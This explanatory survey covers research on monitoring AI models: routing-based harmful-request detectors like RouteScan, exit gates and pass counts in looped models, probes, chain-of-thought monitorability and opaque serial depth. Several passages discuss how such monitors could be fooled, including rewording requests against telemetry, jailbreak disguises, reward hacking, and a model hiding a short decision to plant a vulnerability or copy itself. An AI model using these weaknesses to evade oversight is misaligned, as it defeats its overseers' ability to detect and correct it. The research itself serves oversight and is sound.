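RouteScan, from Lv and colleagues, is the most complete attempt so far to build a detector from totals. It is meant for regulators who must check a hosted model for harmful requests without seeing the prompts, answers or hidden states. It covers only the model's reading of the prompt, so it produces a score before the model writes anything.

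The method uses GPU thread counts as a substitute for the router's count of tokens sent to each expert. A GPU splits its work into threads, small pieces that run in parallel, and an expert that receives more tokens gets more threads. To test the substitution, the team recorded both quantities for OLMoE on one GPU. Across 4,923 runs of single experts, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens. It would be simpler for a cooperative provider to export the router's totals, so thread counts would have a clear advantage only if the auditor could measure the hardware independently.

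RouteScan first turns the thread counts into shares of each layer's total, as Avinash's signatures do with expert counts. Call the share of expert $e$ in layer $l$ $p_{l,e}$. The method then adds four numbers per layer that describe how widely the work is spread. They rest on the active expert count $a_l$, the number of experts that ran at all, and the effective expert count:

$$\tilde a_l = \exp\Big(-\sum_e p_{l,e} \ln p_{l,e}\Big)$$

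Suppose a layer has four experts with shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Three are active, but the effective count is only about 1.9 because their shares are unequal. It would be 3 if their shares were equal. RouteScan divides both counts by the number of experts in the layer, which gives 0.75 and 0.47. The other two layer statistics are the difference between these values, 0.28, and the relative drop from the first to the second, 37%. For gpt-oss-20b, RouteScan represents each request as 24 × 32 shares plus 24 × 4 layer statistics, or 864 numbers.

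Many of these numbers may separate harmful from harmless prompts in one dataset but fail in the next. RouteScan therefore scores each number on how well it separates the two groups and on whether the difference keeps the same direction across datasets and random resamples. It also applies built-in corrections, such as a mild penalty on numbers from late layers, which may be tied to one dataset. It then keeps the highest-scoring numbers until they account for a share of the total score that adapts to the data, so it keeps more numbers when the evidence is spread over many of them.

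The last step is a weighted sum of the remaining numbers, $s$, with weights that the team fits by logistic regression on labelled requests. A sigmoid then converts the sum into a risk score:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from labelled requests that the team kept out of the fitting. RouteScan raises an alarm at 0.5.

### How well RouteScan detects harmful requests

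Lv and colleagues tested four open-weight models on two types of GPU. They trained on several collections of harmful prompts and tested on one that they had left out, repeating this for four collections. The ranges below cover all four and both GPUs:

| Model | AUROC on the collection left out | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.98–1.00 | 89–96% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.95–0.99 | 88–95% |
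| OLMoE | 0.92–1.00 | 85–98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.93–1.00 | 85–96% |

The lowest AUROC was 0.919, for OLMoE on a collection called CatHarmfulQA. All four models are small by current standards.

The harmless prompts in these tests match the harmful ones more closely than in most routing studies. The team made each one by replacing only the malicious words in a harmful prompt, so the detector could not succeed just by telling questions from stories. But it could still rely on the malicious words, so a fair test would also need harmless requests that contain such words and harmful ones that avoid them.

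In a second test, the team trained detectors for the Qwen and DeepSeek models on plain harmful prompts and on prompts disguised with the jailbreak method AutoDAN. They then tested the detectors on two jailbreak methods left out of training, PAIR and CodeChameleon. AUROC stayed above 0.95 in every case, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell as low as 85%, so the detectors' ranking of prompts carried over to the new methods better than the threshold did.

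This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the harmless prompts had no disguise. CodeChameleon hides a request inside code, so a detector could score well by detecting unusual wording. Prompt length may also help, because RouteScan directly uses the number of active experts. In OLMoE, one token activates 8 of a layer's 64 experts, while a long prompt can activate nearly all of them. Testing the detector on harmless requests in the same disguises would show whether it responds to the harm.

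*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how a detector's performance can drop on an unfamiliar kind of harm. The detector uses the full scores at the last token of the prompt, for two models that take both images and text. The version for Qwen3-VL is a weighted sum with only 6,145 parameters. It wrongly blocked 5.5% of safe requests and missed 14.5% of requests that paired a harmless question with an unsafe image. The miss rate for these pairs rose to 83.4% when the team left them out of training. The detector still caught most requests with unsafe text, even when their particular combination of text and image was left out of training.

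Both of the team's detectors caught every request in two further collections, but those contained only unsafe requests, so a detector that blocked everything would have scored just as well. On a general test of image questions, the second model's accuracy fell from 43% to 37% with its detector switched on. If the detector blocked questions regardless of whether the model would have got them right, it blocked about 14% of them, close to the 12% of safe requests it wrongly blocked in the main test.

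### What RouteScan assumes, and what its totals reveal

RouteScan depends on the provider reporting its measurements honestly. An auditor who cannot see prompts has few ways to notice altered or missing records. The auditor could send the service known prompts and check whether the reported totals match, but this would not reveal whether the provider had left out other requests.

It also needs separate thread counts for each request, but on a busy server one operation often covers many requests. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens used 62% of a layer's experts, and a batch of 64 used 95%. Totals for a whole batch would therefore look much the same whether or not one of its requests was harmful.

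The auditor must have labelled examples too, recorded on the same model and hardware. An update can make them out of date.

Lv and colleagues assume that users cannot see the telemetry. If they could, they might reword a request until its totals looked harmless. Hiding the telemetry gives less protection when the model is open-weight, because an attacker can run a copy and compute the routes. The attacker would still have to guess the detector's weights or train a similar detector on public collections of harmful prompts.

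To test privacy, the team wrote prompts based on synthetic medical notes and trained a model to reconstruct them from the totals. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals (word-overlap F1 of 0.16). They recovered no exact name, date, identity number or medical condition. A language model then checked 54 reconstructions for facts that the automatic comparison might have missed and found none.

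The totals still contained some information about the topic. A probe could tell cancer-related prompts from others with an AUROC of 0.75, even in types of scenario it had not trained on. Similar probes for how severe or how recent an illness was did no better than chance on new scenarios.

These tests show only that one attack failed, and a stronger one might do better. The totals also protect short prompts less, because for a single token they are just the list of selected experts, and they become harder to reverse only as more tokens are added. A provider could refuse to export totals for very short requests.

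### Whether routes add anything to reading the text

For a given model and serving setup, the prompt determines the route, apart from rounding and batch effects. A sufficiently good analysis of the prompt, using the same model, could therefore find anything about the request that the route reveals. The route can still help if it makes the relevant information easier to extract, or if nobody is allowed to read the prompt.

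Experiments would have to show whether it makes extraction easier, and Lv and colleagues do not compare RouteScan with a classifier that reads the prompts. Even a simple text classifier might do well, because their harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones mainly in containing malicious words.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, do make such a comparison, though for a different task. They split Qwen3-30B-A3B's written reasoning into short segments and tried to identify what each one does, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. Router scores reached an F1 of 0.709, averaged over six categories, compared with 0.624 for the model's initial token vectors and 0.566 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Phrases such as "Wait" at the start of a segment explain only part of the result, because router scores still reached 0.677 without the first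 five tokens.

So routes can beat simple text methods. They could not have beaten a strong reader in this test, because the labels counted as correct came from GPT-5.5, which had read the full text. Wang and colleagues found that the score of a probe based on selected experts in four layers fell from 0.701 on familiar types of problem to 0.561 on new ones.

Hidden states contain more information than routes, so they give an idea of the most a monitor could gain from reading routes. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, asked whether a monitor needs the internal states from the run that produced the behaviour. In their main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether the writer was in the wrong, after the user has hinted at an answer. The monitor has to predict whether the model would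 have answered differently without the hint.

The monitor is a small set of extra weights that lets the model answer a yes-or-no question about its own stored states. Oldfield and colleagues trained one version on the original run and others on altered reruns of the same conversation. They also tried two simpler methods. The table gives the range of average AUROC over four models:

| What the prediction uses | AUROC |
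|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same text, with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text, packed into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's confidence in its answer | 0.92–0.96 |
| The model's reply when simply asked | 0.64–0.80 |

The original run beat the best rerun for every model, but never by more than 0.014. Its advantage was often larger in cases where a paraphrase changed the model's behavior. Small details of the original run matter most in those cases, and the model's confidence was much less informative about them.

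In the reruns, the same model still processes the text and the monitor still reads its internal states, so these are not text-only monitors. The result suggests that an overseer who has the text and the model can usually rerun the conversation later and lose little. In some experiments that Oldfield and colleagues review, predictors that read only the text did as well as methods with access to hidden states at recalling facts and predicting how a model would behave. Other work found that models explain their own internal states better than outside models do, so the evidence is mixed.

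None of these studies compares routes with a strong text-based detector on harmful requests. A simple test would be to train one detector on the text, one on the routes and one on both, then compare them on requests unlike those in training. Routes would be worth adding if the combined detector caught more harmful requests at the same rate of false alarms. Yang and colleagues have made a similar comparison between routes and hidden states. A probe on the final hidden states of Qwen3-VL had an overall error rate of 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for router scores. Routes contain less information but were just as useful there, possibly because a simpler input is easier to learn from.

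### What to do with an alarm

Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On safe and unsafe requests to Qwen3-VL, the detector from Yang and colleagues comes close to those rates. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

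A service that refused every flagged request would turn away more than 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A test with a few hundred harmless prompts cannot establish a rate that low. Even if 500 harmless prompts produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%.

The same detector could still be useful for triage. It passes on about 5,100 of the 100,000 requests, so a slower and more expensive monitor would have to process only about 5% of the traffic, but five harmful requests would never reach that monitor. This makes sense only if running the monitor on every request costs too much. A host that already runs a good text classifier on every request gains nothing from putting a filter in front of it.

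A host in that position might use the route detector as a second check. If a text classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the route detector's, about 90 harmful and 250 harmless requests would trigger both, so more than a quarter of the double alarms would be correct. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because a harmless question about poisons can mislead both detectors. The usefulness of the second check depends on how much they overlap, which researchers could measure directly.

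The low share of correct alarms is a more serious problem for an auditor who cannot read prompts. The auditor cannot tell from the totals which alarms are real, so someone has to open the flagged messages. In the example, that means reading 4,995 harmless messages to find 95 harmful ones. This is far less intrusive than reading all 100,000, but RouteScan would not end the reading of private messages. Opening a message would also be the only way to learn whether the model had helped, because routes follow the topic of a request more than whether the model refused it, as Zhang and colleagues found.

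## Reading how many passes a token receives

Routes show where the computation for a token happens. In a model with variable depth, an overseer could also log how much computation each token received, measured in layers or passes. A high count may be a sign of hard thinking or, in a reply to a simple question, of reasoning that the text does not show. Whether it is depends partly on the rule that produces the count.

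### Rules for stopping early

An ordinary transformer can save computation through early exit. At an intermediate layer, the software predicts the next token from the current hidden state and skips the remaining layers if the prediction is confident enough. The model's output layer was trained only on hidden states from the final layer, so the software usually needs a small trained component to translate the intermediate state. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), this component is a single square matrix plus an offset.

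Mixture-of-Depths, a 2024 design from Google DeepMind, lets a token skip individual layers rather than every layer after a certain point. A router scores the tokens, the highest-scoring ones go through the layer, and the rest bypass it with their hidden states unchanged. The designers fix the share of tokens that may enter, so during training the number of layers a token goes through depends partly on the other tokens' scores.

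Looped models need a rule for when to stop repeating. The Universal Transformer (2018) has a small trained function that gives each token a halting probability at every pass. As Raschka explains, the model adds up these probabilities and stops working on the token once the sum exceeds a threshold. It also stops if it reaches a maximum number of passes.

Ouro, a family of open-weight looped models, uses a similar idea. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe two sizes, with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and 2.6 billion in 48. Both run the whole stack up to four times. After pass $t$, the exit gate computes a number $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 from the hidden state. This is the probability of stopping now if the model has not already stopped. The probability of having stopped by pass $n$ is therefore

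$$C_n = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

with whatever remains going to the fourth pass. The model exits at the first pass where $C_n$ reaches a threshold $q$. There is no random draw, so the same hidden states always give the same exit.

Here is an example with invented gate outputs:

| Pass | Gate output | Probability of stopping at this pass | Probability of having stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
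| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.42 × 0.45 = 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 4 | Not needed | 0.23 | 1.00 |

A pass count is hard to interpret without knowing the exit rule and its threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the token exits at pass 3. A threshold of 0.5 would give pass 2, and a threshold of 1 would always give pass 4. Adding the gate outputs, as in the Universal Transformer, gives a total of 0.30 after pass 1 and 0.70 after pass 2, so the token would exit at pass 2 with the same 0.65 threshold.

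It also matters what the gate has learned to predict. Zhu and colleagues first trained Ouro's gate together with the rest of the model, then froze the model and trained the gate alone to judge whether another pass was worthwhile. The training target for continuing was

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $I$ is the amount by which the extra pass reduced the prediction error, or zero if it did not. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of about 0.90. The gate therefore estimates how much more computation would help, which differs from difficulty. The next digit of a random telephone number is very hard to predict, but no number of passes would make it easier, so a well-trained gate should exit early.

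Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, uses a fixed stopping rule instead of a trained gate. It has two initial layers, four looped layers and two final layers. The loop starts from random noise and receives the input again at every pass. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, with an average of 32. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports that the stopping rule compares the next-token probabilities after successive passes and ends the loop when their Kullback–Leibler divergence falls below 0.0005. If two candidate tokens move from 69% and 31% to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.0002 and the loop stops. If they move from 65% and 35% to 70% and 30%, it is about 0.006 and the loop continues.

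Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, uses a router in place of a gate. Raschka describes two versions. In one, the router selects which tokens to process at each pass, and tokens it leaves out get no further passes. In the other, the router assigns each token one, two or three passes before the loop begins, so the count is a forecast of how much computation the token will need.

### When the log and the computation disagree

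Even a correctly logged exit may not show how much computation took place. Pagadala examined Ouro's released code and found that it runs every pass, then applies the gate and picks the pass whose hidden state goes to the output layer, so the exit changes the prediction but saves no computation. ByteDance's model card for Ouro 1.4B states that vLLM, a popular serving program, does not support adaptive exit and always runs the full number of passes. The default threshold of 1.0 also means using every pass, so an overseer who logged exits from a default installation would record 4 for every token.

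Software that actually stops early saves time. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, estimate that Ouro-1.4B's gate makes it 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast, depending on the test. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) presents a method for serving requests that exit at different depths. To test it, the researchers recorded each token's exit in advance for three workloads, drawn from instructions, chat logs and scientific papers. At a given threshold, the spread of exits was similar across all three workloads, in both Ouro and Huginn. The operator's threshold therefore affected the counts much more than the kind of text did, and totals over a whole workload would reveal little about what users were asking.

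The gate outputs are more useful than the exit point. They exist even when the software runs every pass, and an overseer can use them to work out where the token would have exited under any threshold. A log should also contain the threshold in use and the number of passes the software actually ran.

Lowering the threshold may also make the model less safe. Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro on 330 harmful prompts at different fixed numbers of passes and found that it gave fewer harmful answers with more passes. An operator who lowers the threshold to save money should therefore repeat the safety tests at the new setting.

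### How early the next token settles

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight looped models of roughly 1 to 3.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, arithmetic questions and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. After every pass, the researchers recorded the most likely next token. They treated a token as decided at the first pass after which this top choice no longer changed.

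| Model | Passes run | Answer tokens decided at pass 1 | Pass by which 90% are decided | Average pass at which the gate fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 80% | 2–5 | 5.9 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 76% | 2–4 | 5.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 1–2 | 4.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 85% | 2–3 | 4.7 |
| Parcae | 8 | 88% | 2–3 | No gate |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 1–2 | No gate |
| LoopUS | 20 | 33% | 2 | 18.7 |
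| Huginn | 16 | 33% | 8–11 | No gate |

In six of the eight models, 76–89% of answer tokens were decided at the first pass. Only Huginn's tokens were decided gradually. On average, Ouro's gates fired 3.2 to 4.1 passes after the token was decided, and LoopUS's gate fired 16.6 passes after. The percentages are averages over four sets of prompts, and the ranges cover the same four sets.

For Ouro, some of this delay comes from how Olszowiec and colleagues measured it. They counted the gate as firing at the first pass from which its output stays above 0.5, whereas Ouro's own rule adds up the probability of having stopped. In the worked example, the output never reaches 0.5, yet the token exits at pass 3. The training target also makes high outputs unlikely. When another pass brings no improvement, $w$ is still 0.44, so the gate learns to give a stopping probability of at most about 0.56. Its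 output will stay above 0.5 only when a further pass is almost certain not to help. The team also ran Ouro for six passes, though its developers trained it for four, and the average firing points all come after the fourth.

The later passes also change the next-token probabilities more than the table suggests. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in these probabilities came after the top choice had stopped changing. These later changes don't affect the output if the model always writes its top choice, as in this study, but they can affect it when tokens are picked at random according to their probabilities, as many services do.

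Later passes also seem to prepare information that later tokens need, even when the current token is already decided. An overseer who watched only the top choice would miss this. When a model writes a token, its attention reads stored information about earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each pass. To save memory, Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one of the four sets for the tokens that Ouro had written. With the set from the last pass, Ouro solved 78.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same as with all four sets. With the set from the first pass, it solved 18.7%. Neither arrangement matches the way Ouro was trained, so the mismatch alone does not explain the drop.

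### Whether harder problems get more passes

The best evidence that depth tracks difficulty comes from small models that must answer immediately. Popescu and colleagues trained looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, allowing up to six passes. The trained gates exited later on expressions with more operations. In models trained without a gate, predictions for longer expressions also stayed uncertain for more passes.

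Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, found a similar pattern in a 30-million-parameter model trained on 2,000 invented facts. Each question required following a chain of one to ten facts. The median pass at which the correct answer first became the top choice rose from 1 for the shortest chains to 4 for the longest, so the number of passes increased with difficulty but did not match the number of facts in the chain.

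In the eight larger models, problem difficulty had almost no effect. Olszowiec and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The number of times a token's top choice changed during the loop differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels in every model. The pass at which Ouro-1.4B's gate output peaked moved by less than a tenth of a pass. Huginn was an exception on arithmetic, where its top choice changed 1.3 times per token for one-digit numbers and 1.7 for three-digit numbers.

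These results may be compatible. A model that can write out its working can handle a harder problem by writing more tokens, each about as easy as those in a simple solution, while a model that must answer in a single token can only use depth. If so, average passes per token would be a poor measure of a request's difficulty in a model that reasons in text. A few tokens at critical steps might still settle late, but averaging over all tokens would hide them. Huginn's result fits this explanation, since answers to arithmetic questions can be very short, but the other seven models did not show the same effect.

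Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B's early predictions can often change in later passes. They asked the model whether pairs of questions from the website Quora, many of them ambiguous, had the same meaning. Over 1,000 pairs, the answer at pass 2 matched the answer at pass 4 only 36.1% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model keeps reconsidering. But with only two possible answers, coin tosses would agree about 50% of the time. The lower figure suggests that pass 2 mostly favoured one answer and pass 4 mostly favoured the other, which could reflect a general shift in the model's bias rather than reconsideration of each pair.

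The type of text can also affect when tokens settle. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 78–83% of tokens settled at the first pass in answers to mathematics and arithmetic questions, compared with 61% in replies to the mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Ordinary prose often allows several good next words, so the top choice may change more easily. Olszowiec and colleagues did not report harmful and harmless requests separately, so we can't tell from this difference whether harmfulness affects when tokens settle.

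Another experiment tested how the gates respond when something is clearly wrong inside the model, by adding random noise to the state at the start of the loop. The higher noise levels made the answers incoherent. In Ouro-2.6B, 22–44% fewer tokens then had a gate output above 0.5, so the model tended to keep looping. In LoopUS, 25–54% more tokens had a high exit probability. Because the same kind of disturbance pushed the two gates in opposite directions, an overseer would have to learn separately for each model what an unusual number of passes means.

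A low count is ambiguous too. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) describes a "readout blind spot". Before predicting a token, most models rescale the hidden state to a standard size, so only its direction affects the prediction. If the loop does not also rescale the state, training does little to limit its size, which can grow very large. In two small models, the final states had average sizes of about 39,000 and 56,000, compared with about 20 when training penalised size.

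The longer a vector is, the less a given push turns it. A sideways push of 5 turns a vector of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but turns one of length 10,000 by only 0.03 degrees. In the models with very long state vectors, extra passes therefore barely changed the prediction, and a confidence-based stopping rule exited at pass 1 on every sequence. A log of those exits would make all the text look easy, but the exits came early because the loop had stopped doing anything useful.

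The model does not appear to store secret reasoning in the size of its hidden state. When Sharma and Vu reset the size to its value after the first pass, the prediction error hardly changed. But changes in size complicate any monitor that measures how far the hidden state moves between passes. Lam-Muir found that about 96% of the squared movement after the answer appeared was along the state's existing direction, which changes the state's size but does not affect the output layer's result. Such a monitor should measure changes in direction separately from changes in size.

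The stopping rule adds further uncertainty, because it alone can change the average number of passes by half a pass or more. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with simple rules based on the model's confidence or on how much its state was changing, using two model sizes and six tests. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases and used fewer passes in seven. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, Ouro-1.4B averaged 3.94 passes with its gate and 3.13 with a simple rule, at practically the same accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the gate averaged 3.43 passes and the simple rule 3.93.

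Pagadala found that which method saves more passes depends on how strictly the researcher limits the loss of accuracy. On 8,517 test questions, a probe trained to predict whether the model's answer would change in later passes saved more passes than Ouro's gate when thresholds had to meet a strict limit, but fewer when the limit was looser. The probe showed no clear advantage over an untrained rule like Huginn's.

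### Reading each pass through the output layer

An overseer can also see what a looped model would predict after each pass by sending the hidden state to the model's output layer early and listing the most likely tokens. This works more directly than in an ordinary transformer because every pass ends at the same point in the network as the final pass. Ouro's developers also trained it to predict the next token after each pass. In Huginn, the state has to go through the two final layers first.

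Ideally, the results would read like a chain of thought, so an overseer could follow reasoning that the model never wrote down. Suppose a model has learned that Ann's teacher is Bob and Bob's teacher is Carla. When asked for the teacher of Ann's teacher, it might show "Bob" after the first pass and "Carla" after the second.

Lam-Muir looked for such intermediate names and found none through the output layer at any pass, for any chain length, even though the model answered nearly all of the questions correctly. The final answer appeared abruptly, usually within a single pass. Lu and colleagues found something similar in Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). According to Olszowiec and colleagues' summary of that study, the predictions depended on which layer the researchers read, swung back and forth, and showed no clear hidden chain of thought.

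Looped models trained differently can give a different result. Lam-Muir cites work on one such model, DiscoLoop, in which the intermediate name was readable in two-step questions. Lam-Muir's own model must have used the intermediate facts in some form to answer correctly, so a blank reading does not show that a model is doing nothing. A trained probe might detect facts that cannot be read through the output layer.

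The output layer is better suited to showing the model's current best answer, though even that can mislead. Zhu and colleagues propose drafting text from an early pass and screening it, so that the software can stop a harmful response before the user sees it. They argue that early predictions are close enough to the final ones for this to work, but in their own test on the Quora questions, the model reversed most of its pass-2 answers by pass 4. Screening a draft could catch some problems sooner, but the final text would need its own check.

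### Whether the loop reveals more than the input does

Probes could get around the limits of the output layer, because they can read the whole hidden state after every pass. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima tested this on a model with 2.3 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on a task where some inputs leaked information that let the model earn the reward without doing the task properly. Fatima then used probes to try to detect the exploit from the hidden state at every depth of the loop.

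The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 at every depth, but this is weak evidence that they can monitor looped models. Probes on the same model also scored 1.0 before reinforcement learning had taught it to exploit the leak, as did probes on the input vectors before any pass had run. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99.

The probes could therefore succeed by detecting the opportunity to cheat, without detecting whether the model took it. Fatima concludes that, for this kind of exploit, the loop added no information beyond what was in the input, and that every study of probes at different depths should include a control that sees only the input. The model is tiny and the leak was plainly visible, so the result does not rule out useful signals elsewhere. Fatima names three classes of exploit for which depth should matter.

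A less extreme version of the problem appears in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which uses probes on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether an answer will be correct. The probes succeeded, but on a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness just as well. Adding the hidden states raised the score by about 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

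A better test of Fatima's question would put the leak in every prompt and measure how well the probe separates cases where the model uses it from cases where the model solves the task honestly. The probe could not then succeed just by detecting the leak. Pass counts need a similar control. Before treating a high count as suspicious, an overseer could predict it from the visible text, the model's confidence and the exit threshold, then check whether the unexplained part is higher when the model misbehaves. None of these studies includes this check.

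## Measuring how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

Pass counts and probes are ways to look for hidden reasoning in a running model. Before training a model, developers can also use its design to calculate a limit on how much reasoning it could do between one readable token and the next.

### The argument that long reasoning has to be written

The case for expecting a limit at all comes from a position paper by researchers at AI companies, institutes and universities. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue roughly as follows:

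1. The most severe harms involve hard tasks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, and hard tasks need long serial computation, in which each step uses the result of the step before.
2. A forward pass, the run through the layers that produces one token, is too shallow for that.
3. In a transformer, the results of late layers can get back to the early layers only through a written token, so long reasoning has to pass through the text.
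4. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can read what they write.

The third step depends on how information moves. Within a forward pass, it moves up from layer to layer and never back down, while attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the top layer can enter the first layer again only when the model writes a token.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its tendency to do so. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating, though perhaps they could have cheated without writing anything. A monitor can use this tendency while it lasts, but a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is evidence of safety only if the model would have had to write out its reasoning to misbehave.

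### How well the steps hold up

Some tasks are serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. One example is squaring a number 1,000 times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by some large number each time. Nobody knows a general shortcut for this. Adding 1,000 numbers takes about as many operations, but a parallel computer can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds.

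*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems when it must answer immediately. If it can first write $T$ intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a logical circuit with $T$ gates can. In the paper's experiments, transformers that answered immediately needed many layers for serial tasks such as repeated squaring, or failed completely, while a few layers were enough for transformers that wrote out their steps. The proof applies to problems that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so it doesn't show how many steps a particular 60-layer model can fit into one pass.

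Small models seem able to do very few reasoning steps without writing them down. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. When the answer was a single stored fact, every model scored at least 99%. When a model first had to work out which other person the question depended on, without writing the name, most models did little better than guessing. Only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

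Larger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) cites work in which frontier models combine several facts in one forward pass and complete longer tasks without written reasoning. It also cites evidence that meaningless filler tokens can improve a model's mathematics. Filler lets an ordinary transformer do more computation in parallel, but does not lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps. A forward pass is still shallow compared with thousands of tokens of reasoning, but with each new generation of models, researchers have to recheck whether it is too shallow for a given task.

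People can usually read a model's written reasoning, but this isn't guaranteed either. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy training that rewards only correct answers may make the writing drift from ordinary language, and that a model could in principle give its words private meanings.

### How much hidden reasoning misbehaviour would need

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that severe harm requires long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say they don't know whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent with permission to delete a company's backups can do great damage in one step.

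A model may need to hide only a short part of its reasoning, even when the whole task is long. Suppose a coding agent plants a weakness in a large program. Writing the program takes long reasoning, all of which the agent can write down truthfully. It only has to conceal the decision to leave out one security check. The depth argument therefore supports monitoring only if the incriminating reasoning is itself long. A lasting goal might need almost no depth, because training can build it into the parameters, where every forward pass can use it.

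Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that some schemes need long hidden reasoning, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company or performing well in training to gain power later. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but at some point it probably has to develop one plan and revise it as obstacles come up. This argument is plausible for schemes that face active opposition, but it isn't backed by a measurement, so the depth at which a model becomes able to plan such a scheme silently is unknown.

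### Calculating opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how long a hidden chain of steps can be, because designers disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replace it with a measure from the theory of computation. They treat the model as a circuit of gates, each of which does one simple operation on at most two numbers. The depth of a function $f$ is

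$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it from input to output. The size limit rules out a giant table of ready-made answers, which would be shallow but impossibly large. To get from depth to opaque serial depth, an analyst marks the points where people can read the intermediate result, such as written tokens, and takes the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

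Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces negative values with zero as its last step.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and removes negative values, which takes 2 levels of gates.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1 level), adds the four products in pairs (2 levels) and removes negative values (1 level), which makes 4.
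- The output multiplies four values and adds them, which makes 3.

The total depth is 9. Width adds little to depth because the units in a layer compute in parallel. With eight units per hidden layer, the network would have 80 weights instead of 24, but its depth would rise only to 11, because each large sum would need just one more level.

Extra passes matter much more. If the toy network repeats its second hidden layer $r$ times, its depth is $2 + 4r + 3$. What happens between repetitions then decides how much of the depth is opaque:

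| Arrangement | Total depth | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 9 | 9 |
| Second hidden layer repeated four times | 21 | 21 |
| Whole network run four times, with a readable result between runs | 36 | 9 |
| Whole network run four times, with an unreadable result between runs | 36 | 36 |

A model that reasons in text is like the case in the third row. It can compute for any length of time, but it must produce something readable after each forward pass.

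### Figures for real models

For real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depth by hand and also wrote a program that reads the model's code. These are their results for Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length:

| Model | By hand | By program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

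The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer text adds almost no depth. For the 1B model, doubling the text's length adds 8 levels.

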